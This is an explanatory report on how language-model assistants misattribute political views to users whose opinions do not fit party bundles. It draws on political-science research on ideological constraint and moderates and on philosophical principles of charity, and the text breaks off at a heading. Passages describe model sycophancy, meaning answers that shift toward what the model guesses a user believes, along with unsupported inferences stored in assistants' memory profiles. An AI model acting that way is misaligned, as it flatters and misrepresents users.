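# How language models misattribute views to users who do not fit standard political categories

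## What it means to misattribute a view

An assistant built on a language model misattributes a view when it ascribes to a user an opinion that the user's words do not support. People reveal a good deal about what they think to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes outright and sometimes in passing. An assistant can easily make this mistake with people whose opinions do not fit together the way a party platform does, because it recognizes part of a familiar set of opinions and attributes the rest to the user.

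### Stances, targets and bundles

A stance is a person's position on a specific thing, called its target. The position can be for, against or qualified. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, list the usual kinds of target as an entity such as Donald Trump, a policy issue such as border control, an event, or a whole claim. Tone is a poor guide to stance. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which supports the policy despite its negative tone.

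A stance is also something a person expresses publicly. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an attitude, which is a privately held evaluation; the two usually match, but not always. An assistant sees only what the user has expressed, so misattribution is judged against what the user wrote. A guess that goes beyond the user's words is a misattribution even if it happens to be right.

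An ideological bundle is a set of opinions on separate issues that often occur together and go by one label. In American politics, "conservative" suggests lower immigration, lower taxes, gun rights and less government in health care. Daffara and colleagues describe ideology similarly, as "a cluster of aligned opinions" that a group shares and that stays fairly stable, whereas stances vary from one individual to the next. Knowing one opinion in a bundle helps in guessing the others, and the political scientist Philip Converse called the strength of this relationship constraint. But Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, cite foundational studies of voters in which fewer than 20% held ideologically consistent views. Many of the rest may have weak opinions or none, rather than strong opinions on both sides. In this report, a non-fitting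 user is someone whose stated opinions cut across the usual bundles, or who rejects the labels for them.

### Four ways to get Ruth wrong

Ruth is an invented American user, and the assistant outputs below are also invented. She writes: "I want immigration cut way down. Everybody should have health insurance, paid for out of taxes. And nuclear should be our main answer to climate change, but only if we settle where the waste goes first. I'm not on anyone's side."

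Suppose she asks for a summary of her position and gets "You support universal health coverage, climate action and a more welcoming immigration system." The last item is a reversal, the opposite of what she wrote. An assistant that inferred her politics from her view on immigration instead of health insurance might have written "You want secure borders and government out of health care", which reverses her view on health care. Both summaries make Ruth's views fit a standard political category. There is nothing unreasonable about wanting both lower immigration and public health insurance, so neither summary can be defended as charity, the rule that an interpreter should, other things equal, read a speaker as reasonable.

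Filling in means giving the user a stance on something she never addressed, as in "Since you want tighter borders, you'll also be worried about new gun laws." She may be, but nothing in her message bears on it. An assistant should distinguish what her words commit her to from what people like her tend to think. Her support for tax-funded insurance for everybody does commit her to a fair amount of public spending on health, so an assistant that points this out isn't filling anything in. It may also tell her that many Americans who want less immigration oppose gun control, because that leaves her own view open.

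Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, shows how readily assistants take the larger step. Scripted users chatted with six assistants about a single topic, such as abortion, and then asked each assistant to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). The placements closely followed the scripted views, and Timoneda counts them as correct. That's hard to dispute for a scripted user who has no other opinions and who asked for a guess. But a real person who wants abortion legal in all cases may also want low taxes and no gun laws, so an assistant that places them on the scale is guessing their views on everything else.

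Some researchers want more inference of this kind. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue for modelling the person behind a message, including their personality and moral values, partly to infer their stances on topics they haven't discussed. This approach is well suited to estimating opinion in a crowd, since the total can be roughly right even if the method gets many individuals wrong. But Ruth is discussing her own views, so an accurate total doesn't help her.

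Flattening a view means dropping its conditions, reasons or degree of strength. "You support nuclear power" flattens Ruth's view because she supports it only once the waste question is settled. "You'd like some limits on immigration" flattens her view too, because it omits how large a cut she wants. Flattening is hard to catch because what remains is usually true, though incomplete. It causes errors when a later question depends on what was dropped. If a bill subsidizes new reactors now and leaves the choice of a storage site for later, the flattened view implies that Ruth is for it, but given what she actually said, she has a serious objection and perhaps opposes it outright.

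Averaging means reporting strong views on different sides as moderate or neutral ones, as when an assistant tells a user, "Overall, you come across as a centrist." On a scale from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right) in American terms, Ruth might score +2 on immigration, −2 on health insurance and +1 on nuclear power, for a mean of about 0.33. A neighbor with no strong feelings about immigration or insurance, and a mild liking for nuclear power, would score 0, 0 and +1 and have the same mean. The mean doesn't show how far their views are from the midpoint, which is 1.67 on average for Ruth and 0.33 for the neighbor.

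Political scientists know this problem from surveys. Aldahoul and colleagues distinguish three ways for a voter to look moderate: having no opinions, having mostly middling ones, or having strong ones that offset each other. Researchers dispute which is most common. One group concluded that most apparent moderates are centrist issue by issue. Another replied that this result is an artifact of the statistical model, and that offsetting strong opinions describe most American voters better. An assistant that calls Ruth a centrist without looking at her answers has, in effect, taken a side in that dispute. When scoring assistants' replies, Timoneda does not count a reply as moderate if it lays out two sides and declines to judge. Ruth has written nothing about abortion, so an assistant should likewise not count her as moderate on it.

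### Labels she has refused

Ruth has declined to take a side, but an assistant may still assign her one by writing "As a populist conservative, you..." Whether that is unfair depends on how much the label adds to what she wrote. "In favor of restricting immigration" adds nothing. "Supporter of single-payer health care" adds a little, because single-payer means one public insurer, and taxes could also pay for private plans. "Conservative" adds a set of opinions on issues such as taxes, guns, abortion and health insurance, and she has contradicted at least the one on health insurance. It also suggests that she belongs with certain people, which she explicitly rejected.

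An assistant can sometimes use a label that the user rejects. If someone wants the state to own all large companies but insists they are not a socialist, an assistant can reasonably answer that most people would call this socialism, provided it presents the word as its own classification and gives the reason. It can't report that the user identifies as a socialist. A workable test for a label is to list what a stranger would expect of someone with that label and look for each item in the user's message. By this test, neither "conservative" nor "progressive" fits Ruth.

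Besides being impolite, a wrong label can steer the model's later answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) described the user to 13 models as one of nine American political types, without stating any opinion. This identity cue, which covers who the user is but not what they think, was enough to move all 13 models' answers towards the politics associated with that type. Fu and colleagues describe a two-step process in which the model works out what such a person would think, then leans that way. With Ruth, the model would misjudge her views at the first step.

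### Slant and disagreement are different problems

A model can have a political slant without misreading anyone. Timoneda also asked the assistants whether abortion should be legal in conversations where the user had revealed nothing. GPT-5.5's first answers averaged 6.79 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). That was the model's own position, since there was no user opinion to get wrong. Most research on politics in language models is about this kind of slant. Aldahoul and colleagues put 43 models on the same scales as American legislators, judges and voters. They found that models with moderate overall scores, rather like Ruth, often held strongly partisan positions on particular topics, in opposite directions.

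Disagreeing with a user's view is also different from misattributing it. "You want immigration cut way down; I think that would leave hospitals short of staff" may annoy her, but it reports her stance accurately before arguing against it. Something similar happened in Timoneda's conversations about abortion. Grok 4.3 argued for restrictions when talking to strongly liberal users, but when those users later asked where they stood, it still placed them towards the liberal end.

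Misattribution is easier to miss when the assistant agrees with the user. "You're right that government should stay out of health care" agrees with Ruth about something she doesn't believe. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what it takes the user to believe or want to hear, depends on a guess about the user. If the guess is wrong, the model may endorse a view the user doesn't hold. Slant, disagreement and misattribution can also occur together. An assistant with a slant may read an ambiguous remark in the direction of its own politics, then argue with that reading. A reviewer can find the misattribution by comparing the stance the assistant ascribed to the user with what the user wrote, regardless of the assistant's own opinion of immigration.

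### Where it happens, and what the assistant has to go on

The failure arises on three occasions: when a model classifies what someone wrote, when it summarizes it, and when it responds.

Classifying a view means choosing from a fixed list of labels. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning et al., 2026) used the customary three, favor, against and neutral, where neutral had to cover text with no discernible stance, unrelated text, plain information and anything too ambiguous to classify. None of these labels fits Ruth's sentence about nuclear power well. Over 2,584 Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6, the strongest system tested, confused favor with against only 35 times but made 620 errors that involved neutral. The conversations were not a sample of users who don't fit standard political categories, so the ratio may not carry over to people like Ruth.

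If a summary misattributes a view to Ruth, she can object when she sees it. But a misattribution can also shape a response that says nothing about her. For example, she might ask what a new health bill would do and get an explanation written for someone who distrusts government programs. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a roughly similar experiment. ChatGPT received remarks by invented personas through its memory and custom instructions. None of the personas named their politics, but ChatGPT's answers followed the political views it had inferred.

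An assistant can get information about a user from the current message, a stored profile, or past chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that uses many conversations to keep a picture of the user up to date. A remark Ruth made in March can therefore shape an answer in June, whether or not her condition about waste was kept with it.

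*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the accuracy of these profiles using 2,050 memory entries from real users' ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. A second model, acting as judge, rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences from what the user had written, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries were rated low because they drew on uploaded files that the judge could not see. In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana." That inference is probably correct, but the same kind of inference from "Give me arguments for cutting immigration" to "User wants immigration cut" would be wrong for a student who is only preparing for a debate.

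It is hard for users to catch such entries. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants' memory, found that people can see only a fraction of what the assistants store about them. Users can also reveal their political alignment without discussing politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models can reliably identify people's alignment from forum posts that are not explicitly political.

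Very few studies have asked real users whether a model's picture of their politics is right. One exception is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), which studied 38 students at American colleges who had each used a chatbot for about two weeks. Two models read each student's chats and wrote their best guess at the student's politics, which the student then rated. 71% of the students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. The remaining cases are not all errors, because they include some where the model declined to guess, often after chats that had revealed nothing political. Both models are well behind current ones, and the researchers instructed them to infer as much as possible, which an ordinary user would seldom do.

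The same mistake can occur outside politics. A Catholic who goes to Mass every week may want women priests, a vegetarian may defend animal testing for medicines, and a programmer who uses AI all day may want it heavily regulated. An assistant can wrongly assume that any of them holds the view typical of their group. The research, however, is mostly about politics, and mostly about the United States. Fu and colleagues warn that their left-right axis does not carry over to other political systems. Research on models' own leanings covers more countries, and Aldahoul and colleagues list Brazil, China, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but it measures slant, not how well a model infers its users' views. Who counts as non-fitting also varies by country. In Denmark the Social Democrats have combined a strict line on immigration with support for tax-funded health care, and two of Ruth's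 three opinions would look quite ordinary there.

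## How well one opinion predicts another

An assistant that guesses Ruth's view on health insurance from her view on immigration assumes that the two go together. That assumption is reasonable for Americans in general. How reasonable it is depends on how closely people's opinions on different issues are correlated, which political scientists have measured and argued about since the 1960s.

### What goes with what

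Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, measured constraint by how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. In one example, most observers would guess that a person who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, is a conservative who also dislikes nationalized industry, federal aid to schools and steeply progressive taxes.

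Logic explains few of the links between people's opinions. Nobody can coherently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance together, but few combinations of views are ruled out this way. Converse thought the main source of constraint was social. A small number of people assemble a package of ideas, and everyone else adopts it as a package, learning "what goes with what" but often not why. The Shakers, an American religious sect, lived apart from the world, dressed plainly and shared their property, but they also prized labor-saving devices and built a forerunner of the washing machine. Visitors who knew the Amish had wrongly inferred that the Shakers would shun machinery too.

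People who follow politics closely know best which opinions usually go together. Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public, using similar questions about jobs, schools, housing and foreign affairs, and measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated (0 means no association). Between domestic issues, the average was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. Between issues and party preference, it was 0.39 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public. The candidates' pattern did not always hold for the public. Candidates who favored federal aid to education also tended to favor involvement abroad, but for ordinary Americans it would have been more accurate to assume no connection than to assume the same one.

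Even a label people choose for themselves can mislead. One man Converse's team interviewed called himself a strong Socialist, because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. He also felt strongly that electric power and housing should be left to private business. In the 1956 interviews, only about 2.5% of the sample relied on anything like a liberal-conservative scale when discussing parties and candidates, and another 9% mentioned one but made little use of it.

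The public's opinions still had some structure. Their answers to two questions about Black Americans, one on school desegregation and one on fair treatment in jobs and housing, had an association of 0.57, compared with 0.31 for the candidates on a roughly similar pair. Converse's explanation was that many people judge policies by how they feel about the group affected. Those feelings could predict their opinions quite well, unlike the label "liberal" or "conservative" alone.

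The American parties have sorted themselves more neatly since the 1950s, so the same comparison would probably give higher numbers today. The gap between politically engaged people and everyone else still matters for language models because engaged people write most of the political text that models learn from. A model may well learn the candidates' level of constraint and apply it to the public, which could be one reason simulated survey respondents' opinions are too consistent with one another.

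### A good guess, six times over

Suppose that everyone leans left or right overall, and that a person's opinion on any one issue has a 0.8 chance of following their leaning, independently of their other opinions given that leaning. An assistant that knows a user's leaning and guesses six opinions from it will get 4.8 right on average, but it will get all six right for only about 26% of users (0.8⁶). It will get at least one wrong for nearly three users in four, with exactly one error for about 39% of users and two or more for about 34%.

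Usually the assistant doesn't know a user's leaning and has to infer it from an opinion, which makes its guess about the user's other opinions less accurate. If half of people lean each way, one right-wing opinion makes a right-wing leaning 80% likely. The chance that a second opinion is also right-wing is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. More right-wing opinions raise this chance, but never above 0.8. After five in a row, the user almost certainly leans right, but there is still a one in five chance that the sixth opinion is left-wing.

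Ruth's views on immigration and health insurance suggest opposite political leanings, so in this example they cancel out. Even after reading two clear political statements, the assistant is back to even odds on her leaning and on any third issue, such as guns.

The independence assumption is too simple. Someone whose religion pulls them to the right on abortion may feel the same pull on assisted dying, so people who depart from the bundle on one issue are probably more likely to depart from it on others. If the chance of matching the bundle on each issue were still 0.8, more than 26% of people would match it perfectly, and the rest would be further from it on average than the example suggests.

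### What Ruth's own words should do to the guess

Ruth didn't leave the assistant to guess about health insurance. Bayes' rule shows how much weight her statement should get against the bundle. It combines the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, called the prior, with how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Let S be the hypothesis that Ruth supports tax-funded insurance for everybody, and w the sentence in which she says so:

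P(S | w) = P(w | S) P(S) / [P(w | S) P(S) + P(w | not S) P(not S)]

In this invented example, 25% of Americans who want much less immigration support such insurance, so the prior from the bundle is 25%. Among people who write about health care, half of supporters would write something like Ruth's sentence, compared with 1 in 200 opponents, who might be joking or quoting somebody. The probability that Ruth supports the insurance is then (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.005 × 0.75), or 97%. With a prior of only 5%, it would still be 84%. Supporters are 100 times more likely than opponents to write that sentence, which outweighs almost any prior based on a bundle.

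An assistant can go wrong by giving her words too little weight. If it treats the sentence as only twice as likely to come from a supporter, it puts the chance that she supports public insurance at 40%, so its best guess is still that she opposes it, the reverse of her view. It can also omit the sentence when summarizing a long conversation, for instance, and return to the original 25%.

A subtler mistake is to count the bundle twice. Suppose Ruth had written only "Nobody should go broke because they got sick", and that supporters are five times likelier than opponents to write this. The probability that she is a supporter is then about 63%. But an assistant might first interpret the remark as being about private charity because Ruth is probably a conservative, and then lower the probability again for the same reason. Applying the same prior twice gives 36%, so the assistant would conclude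 that Ruth is probably an opponent.

Language models may not compute anything like this when they write a reply, but the calculation is a standard for judging the reply. When a user has written nothing on a subject, guessing from the bundle may still be the best option available. Among 1,000 people who share Ruth's view on immigration, an assistant that always guessed opposition to public insurance would be right about 750 of them and wrong about the other 250, who are the non-fitting users.

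### Three kinds of survey respondent

How often the guess fails depends on how many people have opinions that follow a single leaning. The dispute over apparent moderates, who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers, bears on that number. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) tried to separate three groups among them: real centrists, people with real opinions that don't line up, and people who weren't paying attention. They used American surveys from 2010 to 2018 with 285,485 respondents and at least 20 policy questions each, the minimum their tests showed they needed.

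If three questions each have a liberal (L) and a conservative (C) answer, they can be ordered so that the conservative answer is least popular on the first and most popular on the third. A person whose views come from one point on a left-right line will then answer LLL, LLC, LCC or CCC. LLC and CLL are both mixed sets of answers, but someone on the center-left would give LLC, while no point on the line produces CLL.

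Real answers contain slips, so Fowler and colleagues work with probabilities. For person i and question j, the chance of a "yes" takes one of three forms:

- **One-dimensional:** Λ(βⱼ(xᵢ − αⱼ)). Here xᵢ is the person's place on the left-right line, αⱼ is the place on the line where people split evenly on the question, and βⱼ is how sharply the question divides left from right. Λ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability.
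- **Idiosyncratic:** λⱼ. Each question has its own rate of "yes" answers, which is the same for everyone of this type. A person's answer to one question doesn't help to predict their answer to another.
- **Inattentive:** 0.5. The person might as well be flipping a coin.

A computer then searches for the values, and the share of each type, that make the actual answers most likely. Statisticians call this a mixture model. Bayes' rule then gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each type. Across all the surveys combined, Fowler and colleagues estimated that 72.8% of respondents were one-dimensional, 20.7% idiosyncratic and 6.5% inattentive, though the one-dimensional share ranged from 62% to 82% between surveys. They defined moderates as the middle third of the one-dimensional group. They concluded that many people with mixed answers hold genuinely centrist views.

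The researchers also checked the result against individual questions. The 2010 survey asked separately about abolishing the minimum wage and about raising it to $15 an hour. One-dimensional respondents near the middle of the scale were much more likely than other respondents to reject both ideas, as expected of centrists. The same kind of respondent also took fewer extreme positions than liberals and conservatives did on policy questions that the researchers had kept out of the model.

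Both checks support the centrist reading only mildly. A person who rejects both minimum-wage proposals might want no change or might want $14. Fowler and colleagues also counted a position as extreme only if fewer than 35% of respondents took it, so a strong opinion that many people share would not count as extreme.

### Why a line fits more people than a point

In *Moderates*, a critique that borrows the original paper's title, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue that the high share of one-dimensional voters comes from the geometry of the method. The one-dimensional formula includes xᵢ, which varies from person to person, so it allows a different pattern of answers at each point on the line. The idiosyncratic formula has only λⱼ, so everyone of that type must share a single pattern. A liberal who opposes abortion and a conservative who supports abortion rights both have idiosyncratic views,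 but one value of λⱼ for abortion can't describe them both. The method usually classifies people who don't fit the shared pattern as one-dimensional, because a point on the line is closer to their answers.

Broockman and Lauderdale illustrate this with 2,500 simulated voters who answer 50 questions in each of two areas, which could be economic and social policy. Views in the two areas are correlated, but many voters are liberal in one and conservative in the other. On a chart with one area on each axis, consistent liberals are at the bottom left, consistent conservatives are at the top right, and voters with mixed views are in the other two corners. The method draws its line from the consistent liberals to the consistent conservatives and places its single point in one of the mixed corners. It classifies voters in that corner as idiosyncratic. Voters in the opposite corner fit the line just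 as badly, but the method classifies them as one-dimensional, and as moderates because they are closest to the middle of the line.

Broockman and Lauderdale's *Online Appendix* (2025) also reports that the point's location changes when they rerun the simulation, and that the problem remains when views in the two areas are unrelated. If Ruth is in one mixed corner and a libertarian who wants open borders and private health insurance is in the other, the method might correctly classify Ruth's views as unusual but call the libertarian a centrist, or do the reverse. Which of them it gets right has little to do with either person's opinions.

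Published results from real surveys look much like this. Fowler and colleagues report that, in the 2016 to 2018 surveys, 81% of their idiosyncratic group wanted a higher minimum wage and 85% wanted to ban late-term abortion. These figures suggest a recognizable kind of voter who is left-wing on wages and conservative on abortion, a pattern that a libertarian would not fit.

Someone with strong conservative views on one issue and strong liberal views on another ends up in the middle of the line. Suppose they answer five questions on immigration conservatively and five on health care liberally, and all ten questions are equally sharp and split people at 0. The probability of these answers from someone at position x is Λ(x)⁵ × (1 − Λ(x))⁵, which is highest at x = 0. At x = 1 it is less than a third as high, because moving right lowers the probability of the health care answers by a larger factor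 than it raises the probability of the immigration answers. The probability falls in the same way to the left of 0. When questions are equally sharp, the estimated position depends only on how many answers were conservative, not on which ones.

In a larger simulation, Broockman and Lauderdale created 5,000 voters whose views in each of 15 policy areas were unrelated to their views in the other 14, along with 5,000 pure ideologues and 5,000 voters in between. All three groups held moderate opinions on a third of issues. The method wrongly classified 75% of the first group as one-dimensional. It classified 44% of them as moderates, compared with 18% of the pure ideologues. In another run, described in the appendix, a block of like-minded libertarians took over the idiosyncratic category completely, and the method classified 97% of the voters with unrelated views as one-dimensional.

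Simulated voters can show that a method can fail, but not how often it failed with real voters. In a test closer to the real data, Broockman and Lauderdale generated artificial surveys in which all respondents came from the same statistical process, but the answers to each pair of questions were correlated as in the original surveys. The method classified about the same share of voters as one-dimensional as it had in the original surveys. It would apparently have produced a figure near 73% whether or not the three types existed.

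Fowler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, although Broockman and Lauderdale thank Fowler for feedback. The original article contains two partial defenses. First, the method recovered the right shares in simulations, but Broockman and Lauderdale point out that the simulated answers came from the same three formulas, so they could not have exposed this problem. Second, a two-dimensional version of the model classified even fewer people as idiosyncratic. Fowler and colleagues take this as a sign that public opinion may have more structure than their main estimate suggests. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that a two-dimensional model is even more flexible than a one-dimensional model.

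Both sides are partly right about people whose views fit two dimensions but not one. If someone is reliably left-wing on economics and right-wing on social questions, an observer who knew both positions could predict their opinions well. But the critique attacks the claim that people in the middle of a single left-right scale are centrists, and this person would be in the middle without being one.

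The number of centrists is still uncertain, but other research suggests there are fewer than Fowler and colleagues found. In studies that Broockman and Lauderdale cite, one dimension explains about 30% of the variation in the opinions people express, and about 25% of the variation that is stable over time. On a typical issue, only 18% of voters favor something more moderate than both parties' positions, and people with mixed views are no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives. Some of these studies are Broockman's or Lauderdale's own, and they measure somewhat different things, so their results can't be compared directly with the 73%.

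Settling the matter would take different surveys. A yes-or-no question can't record a moderate opinion, so Broockman and Lauderdale recommend scales of five or seven options, some of them moderate. They also recommend asking the same people again later. A conservative who supports abortion rights in one survey may have answered by mistake, but if they give the same answer a year later, they probably mean it. An assistant faces a similar uncertainty when a user makes one remark that doesn't fit their other views, but it can ask the user about it.

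### Nine groups instead of two

If two categories fit people badly, more categories might fit them better. In 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, published a typology called *Beyond Red vs. Blue*. It surveyed about 10,000 American adults on their values and policy views and used cluster analysis, which groups people whose answers resemble each other, to sort them into nine groups:

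| Side | Groups and share of the public |
|---|---|
| Leaning Republican | Faith and Flag Conservatives (10%), Committed Conservatives (7%), Populist Right (11%), Ambivalent Right (12%) |
| No clear lean | Stressed Sideliners (15%) |
| Leaning Democratic | Outsider Left (10%), Democratic Mainstays (16%), Establishment Liberals (13%), Progressive Left (6%) |

The typology captures combinations of views that a single left-right scale misses. The Populist Right, for example, wants less immigration but is also hostile to big corporations, so an assistant that knew a user belonged to this group would have less reason to assume the user favored big business. The typology also gives reason not to treat the political middle as a single group, since the three groups with the most self-described independents, the Ambivalent Right, the Stressed Sideliners and the Outsider Left, have very little in common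 politically.

Ruth would still be hard to place in one of Pew's nine groups. Her view on immigration suggests the Populist Right, where her support for tax-funded insurance would be unusual. The Stressed Sideliners hold a mix of liberal and conservative opinions, but their main distinguishing feature is a lack of interest in politics, and Ruth's condition about nuclear waste suggests that she is interested. Pew's method assigns everyone to one group, including people who are about equally close to two. Even if knowing a person's finer group raised the chance of guessing each opinion from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of getting all six right would rise from 26% to 53%, so at least one guess would still be wrong for almost half of users.

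### What a middle score leaves out

People who place themselves in the middle are as varied as those whom researchers put there. When YouGov asked American adults to describe their politics on a seven-point scale, "center" was the most common answer, at 21%, and another 14% weren't sure where they belonged. The newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) reports that self-described moderates want very different things and that their answers, given in their own words, did not form a coherent centrist ideology, though it says moderates may still reward candidates who seem restrained.

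Clarke, Eckerle and colleagues (2025), in *Extremism at the center*, studied people who choose the exact midpoint of the left-right scale. They made up 652 of the 2,179 respondents in a 2019 Australian survey and 1,818 of 8,280 in a 2020 American one. Earlier research had found that this group includes centrists, people who mix left-wing and right-wing positions, people who don't know what "left" and "right" mean, and people with little interest in politics. Clarke and colleagues suspect that it also includes populists, since someone who thinks both left and right serve a corrupt elite may see the midpoint as the only honest answer.

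Attitudes at the midpoint of the left-right scale often don't fall between those of the center-left and the center-right, which suggests that people there don't all hold mild versions of the views on either side. Clarke and colleagues cite a large New Zealand study in which belief in conspiracy theories was high at both ends of the scale, lower between the ends and the middle, and high again at the exact midpoint. If an assistant knew only that a user had answered 5 out of 10, and assumed that the user had mild opinions and trusted institutions, it would be badly wrong about some of those users.

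A score calculated from a user's opinions has the same weakness, as the comparison of Ruth with her mildly opinionated neighbor showed. Six issues, each with a liberal and a conservative answer, allow 64 different sets of opinions, but counting the conservative answers gives only seven possible scores. Twenty of the 64 sets have three answers of each kind and share the middle score. If an assistant saves "moderate" to Ruth's profile, it can't later work out from that word that she wants immigration cut sharply.

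## Charity as a rule for attributing beliefs

An assistant can learn from statistics what people who resemble Ruth usually think, but not how to interpret her sentences. Philosophers of language have proposed several rules for interpretation, all called charity. The same name is used for a rule about criticizing arguments fairly, but the rules discussed here are for the more basic task of working out what someone means and believes. An assistant would treat Ruth better under some of these rules than under others.

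### Making a speaker's sentences true

Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in a 1959 article, *Substances without Substrata*. He imagined a man, Charles, who makes five statements about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, couldn't stop using the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boadicea. To find out whom Charles means, Wilson proposed choosing the person who makes the most of these statements true. Boadicea's actual husband, a British king, fits only the last one. Julius Caesar fits the other four, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

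An interpreter who follows Wilson's rule makes as many of the speaker's statements true as possible, but can still leave the speaker with a false belief. Suppose Ruth writes that Americans get Medicare at 65, that payroll taxes help to pay for it, and that it's only for poor people. Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, fits only the last remark, so she means Medicare and is mistaken about who qualifies. The rule is much less useful for a sentence like "I want immigration cut way down". There is no agreed list of true and false policy preferences, so an interpreter who tried to make that sentence "true" would have to use their own politics.

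In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) applied the idea to whole languages. He imagined a linguist who meets people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, one of them says "Gavagai", and she tentatively translates this as "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would say. She tests the translation by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear, and when an owl does, and watching whether people assent or dissent. Quine thought that if her translations have people asserting startlingly false things, she should suspect that the translations are wrong before she suspects that the people are.

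Quine thought the same holds between speakers of one language. If reading a neighbor's "cool" or "hopefully" in our own sense would make the message absurd, we assume that the neighbor means something different by the word. If Ruth had written "Close the border and let more workers in", an assistant could reasonably avoid absurdity by taking "close" to mean stopping illegal crossings. Nothing in her actual message is absurd, so the assistant has no such reason to reinterpret her words.

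Her word "everybody" is harder to interpret. Her view on immigration raises the question of whether it includes recent immigrants. Both readings are sensible, so a rule against absurd readings doesn't help to choose between them. An assistant can repeat "everybody" in a summary or ask her what she meant.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, took up the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and many later essays. Whether someone says "Gavagai" depends on what the word means and on what they believe is in front of them. A linguist could infer either the meaning or the speaker's beliefs if she knew the other, but at the start she knows neither.

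Davidson's way out runs roughly as follows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*:

1. The interpreter notes which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. He holds "Gavagai" true at noon on Saturday, when a rabbit is in view.
2. She assumes that his beliefs about his immediate surroundings are mostly true, so he believes that a rabbit is there.
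3. After enough similar cases, she concludes that "Gavagai" is true, when he says it, if and only if he can see a rabbit.
4. She uses these provisional meanings to attribute further beliefs to him, and keeps revising both until they fit his behavior as a whole.

Davidson sometimes described charity as interpretation that "optimizes agreement" between interpreter and speaker, while allowing for errors the interpreter can explain. He later distinguished two principles within charity. Coherence means finding the speaker largely rational in reasoning and in acting on beliefs and desires. Correspondence means taking the speaker to be responding to the same world as the interpreter, and to be mostly right about it.

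In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig finds three formulations of correspondence in Davidson's work: speakers mostly agree with the interpreter, the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and their beliefs are mostly true, particularly those about their surroundings. Ludwig argues that only the third lets the interpreter begin interpreting, because it connects the speaker's beliefs to things both can observe.

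In an interview with the philosopher Ernest Lepore, Davidson called the word "charity" a misnomer because it suggests that the interpreter chooses to be kind. Davidson thought the interpreter had no choice. If a creature's sounds showed no logic and no connection to a shared world, the interpreter should conclude that there was nothing to interpret, not that the creature had silly beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that further evidence can still overturn any single attribution of a belief, though not the principle itself.

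Correspondence works best for sentences about things the speaker and interpreter can both observe, such as rabbits and rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the less directly a sentence is tied to the observable world, the more ways a speaker can reasonably come to believe something the interpreter thinks is false. Ruth's opinion on immigration is far removed from anything she and an assistant could both observe. The principle gives an assistant good reason to think that by "nuclear" she means nuclear power, but almost no reason to think that she shares the assistant's opinion of nuclear power.

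An interpreter who tried to maximize agreement on each issue would interpret Ruth's views as closer to their own than they are. An assistant that favored immigration might take "cut way down" as exasperation with a badly run system. One that disliked government programs might take insurance "paid for out of taxes" to mean a tax credit for buying a private plan. From the same message, the two assistants would attribute different views to Ruth, each set resembling the assistant's own. *A New Approach to Charity* warns that with too much charity "we will seek understanding of others to find only ourselves."

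This is not quite fair to Davidson. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, does say that the method leads any successful interpreter to find the speaker's beliefs largely like the interpreter's own. But most of those beliefs are mundane. In Ludwig's example, a person who believes there is a gun in the desk drawer must also believe that guns fire bullets and that drawers open. Ruth and an assistant agree that immigrants come from other countries, that insurance pays medical bills, that reactors leave waste, and on thousands of similar points. Their disagreement about how many immigrants to admit is tiny by comparison, and they couldn't have it unless they meant roughly the same thing by "immigrant".

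Clough (2026), in *The Principle of Charity and the Practice of Peace*, applies Davidson to the 2024 American presidential campaign, when people on both sides kept saying that half the country was crazy. They called their opponents' beliefs mistaken and immoral, but also impossible to understand. Clough considers this combination of charges self-defeating. Nobody can tell that a belief is mistaken without some idea of what it is. Clough still thinks opponents can be hard to understand, and follows the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg in tracing the obstacles to people's habits, surroundings and interests, which differ from case to case. Ruth's four sentences are quite easy to understand, so if an assistant finds her hard to place, the obstacle is probably a habit it learned from other people's political writing.

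### In the speaker's place

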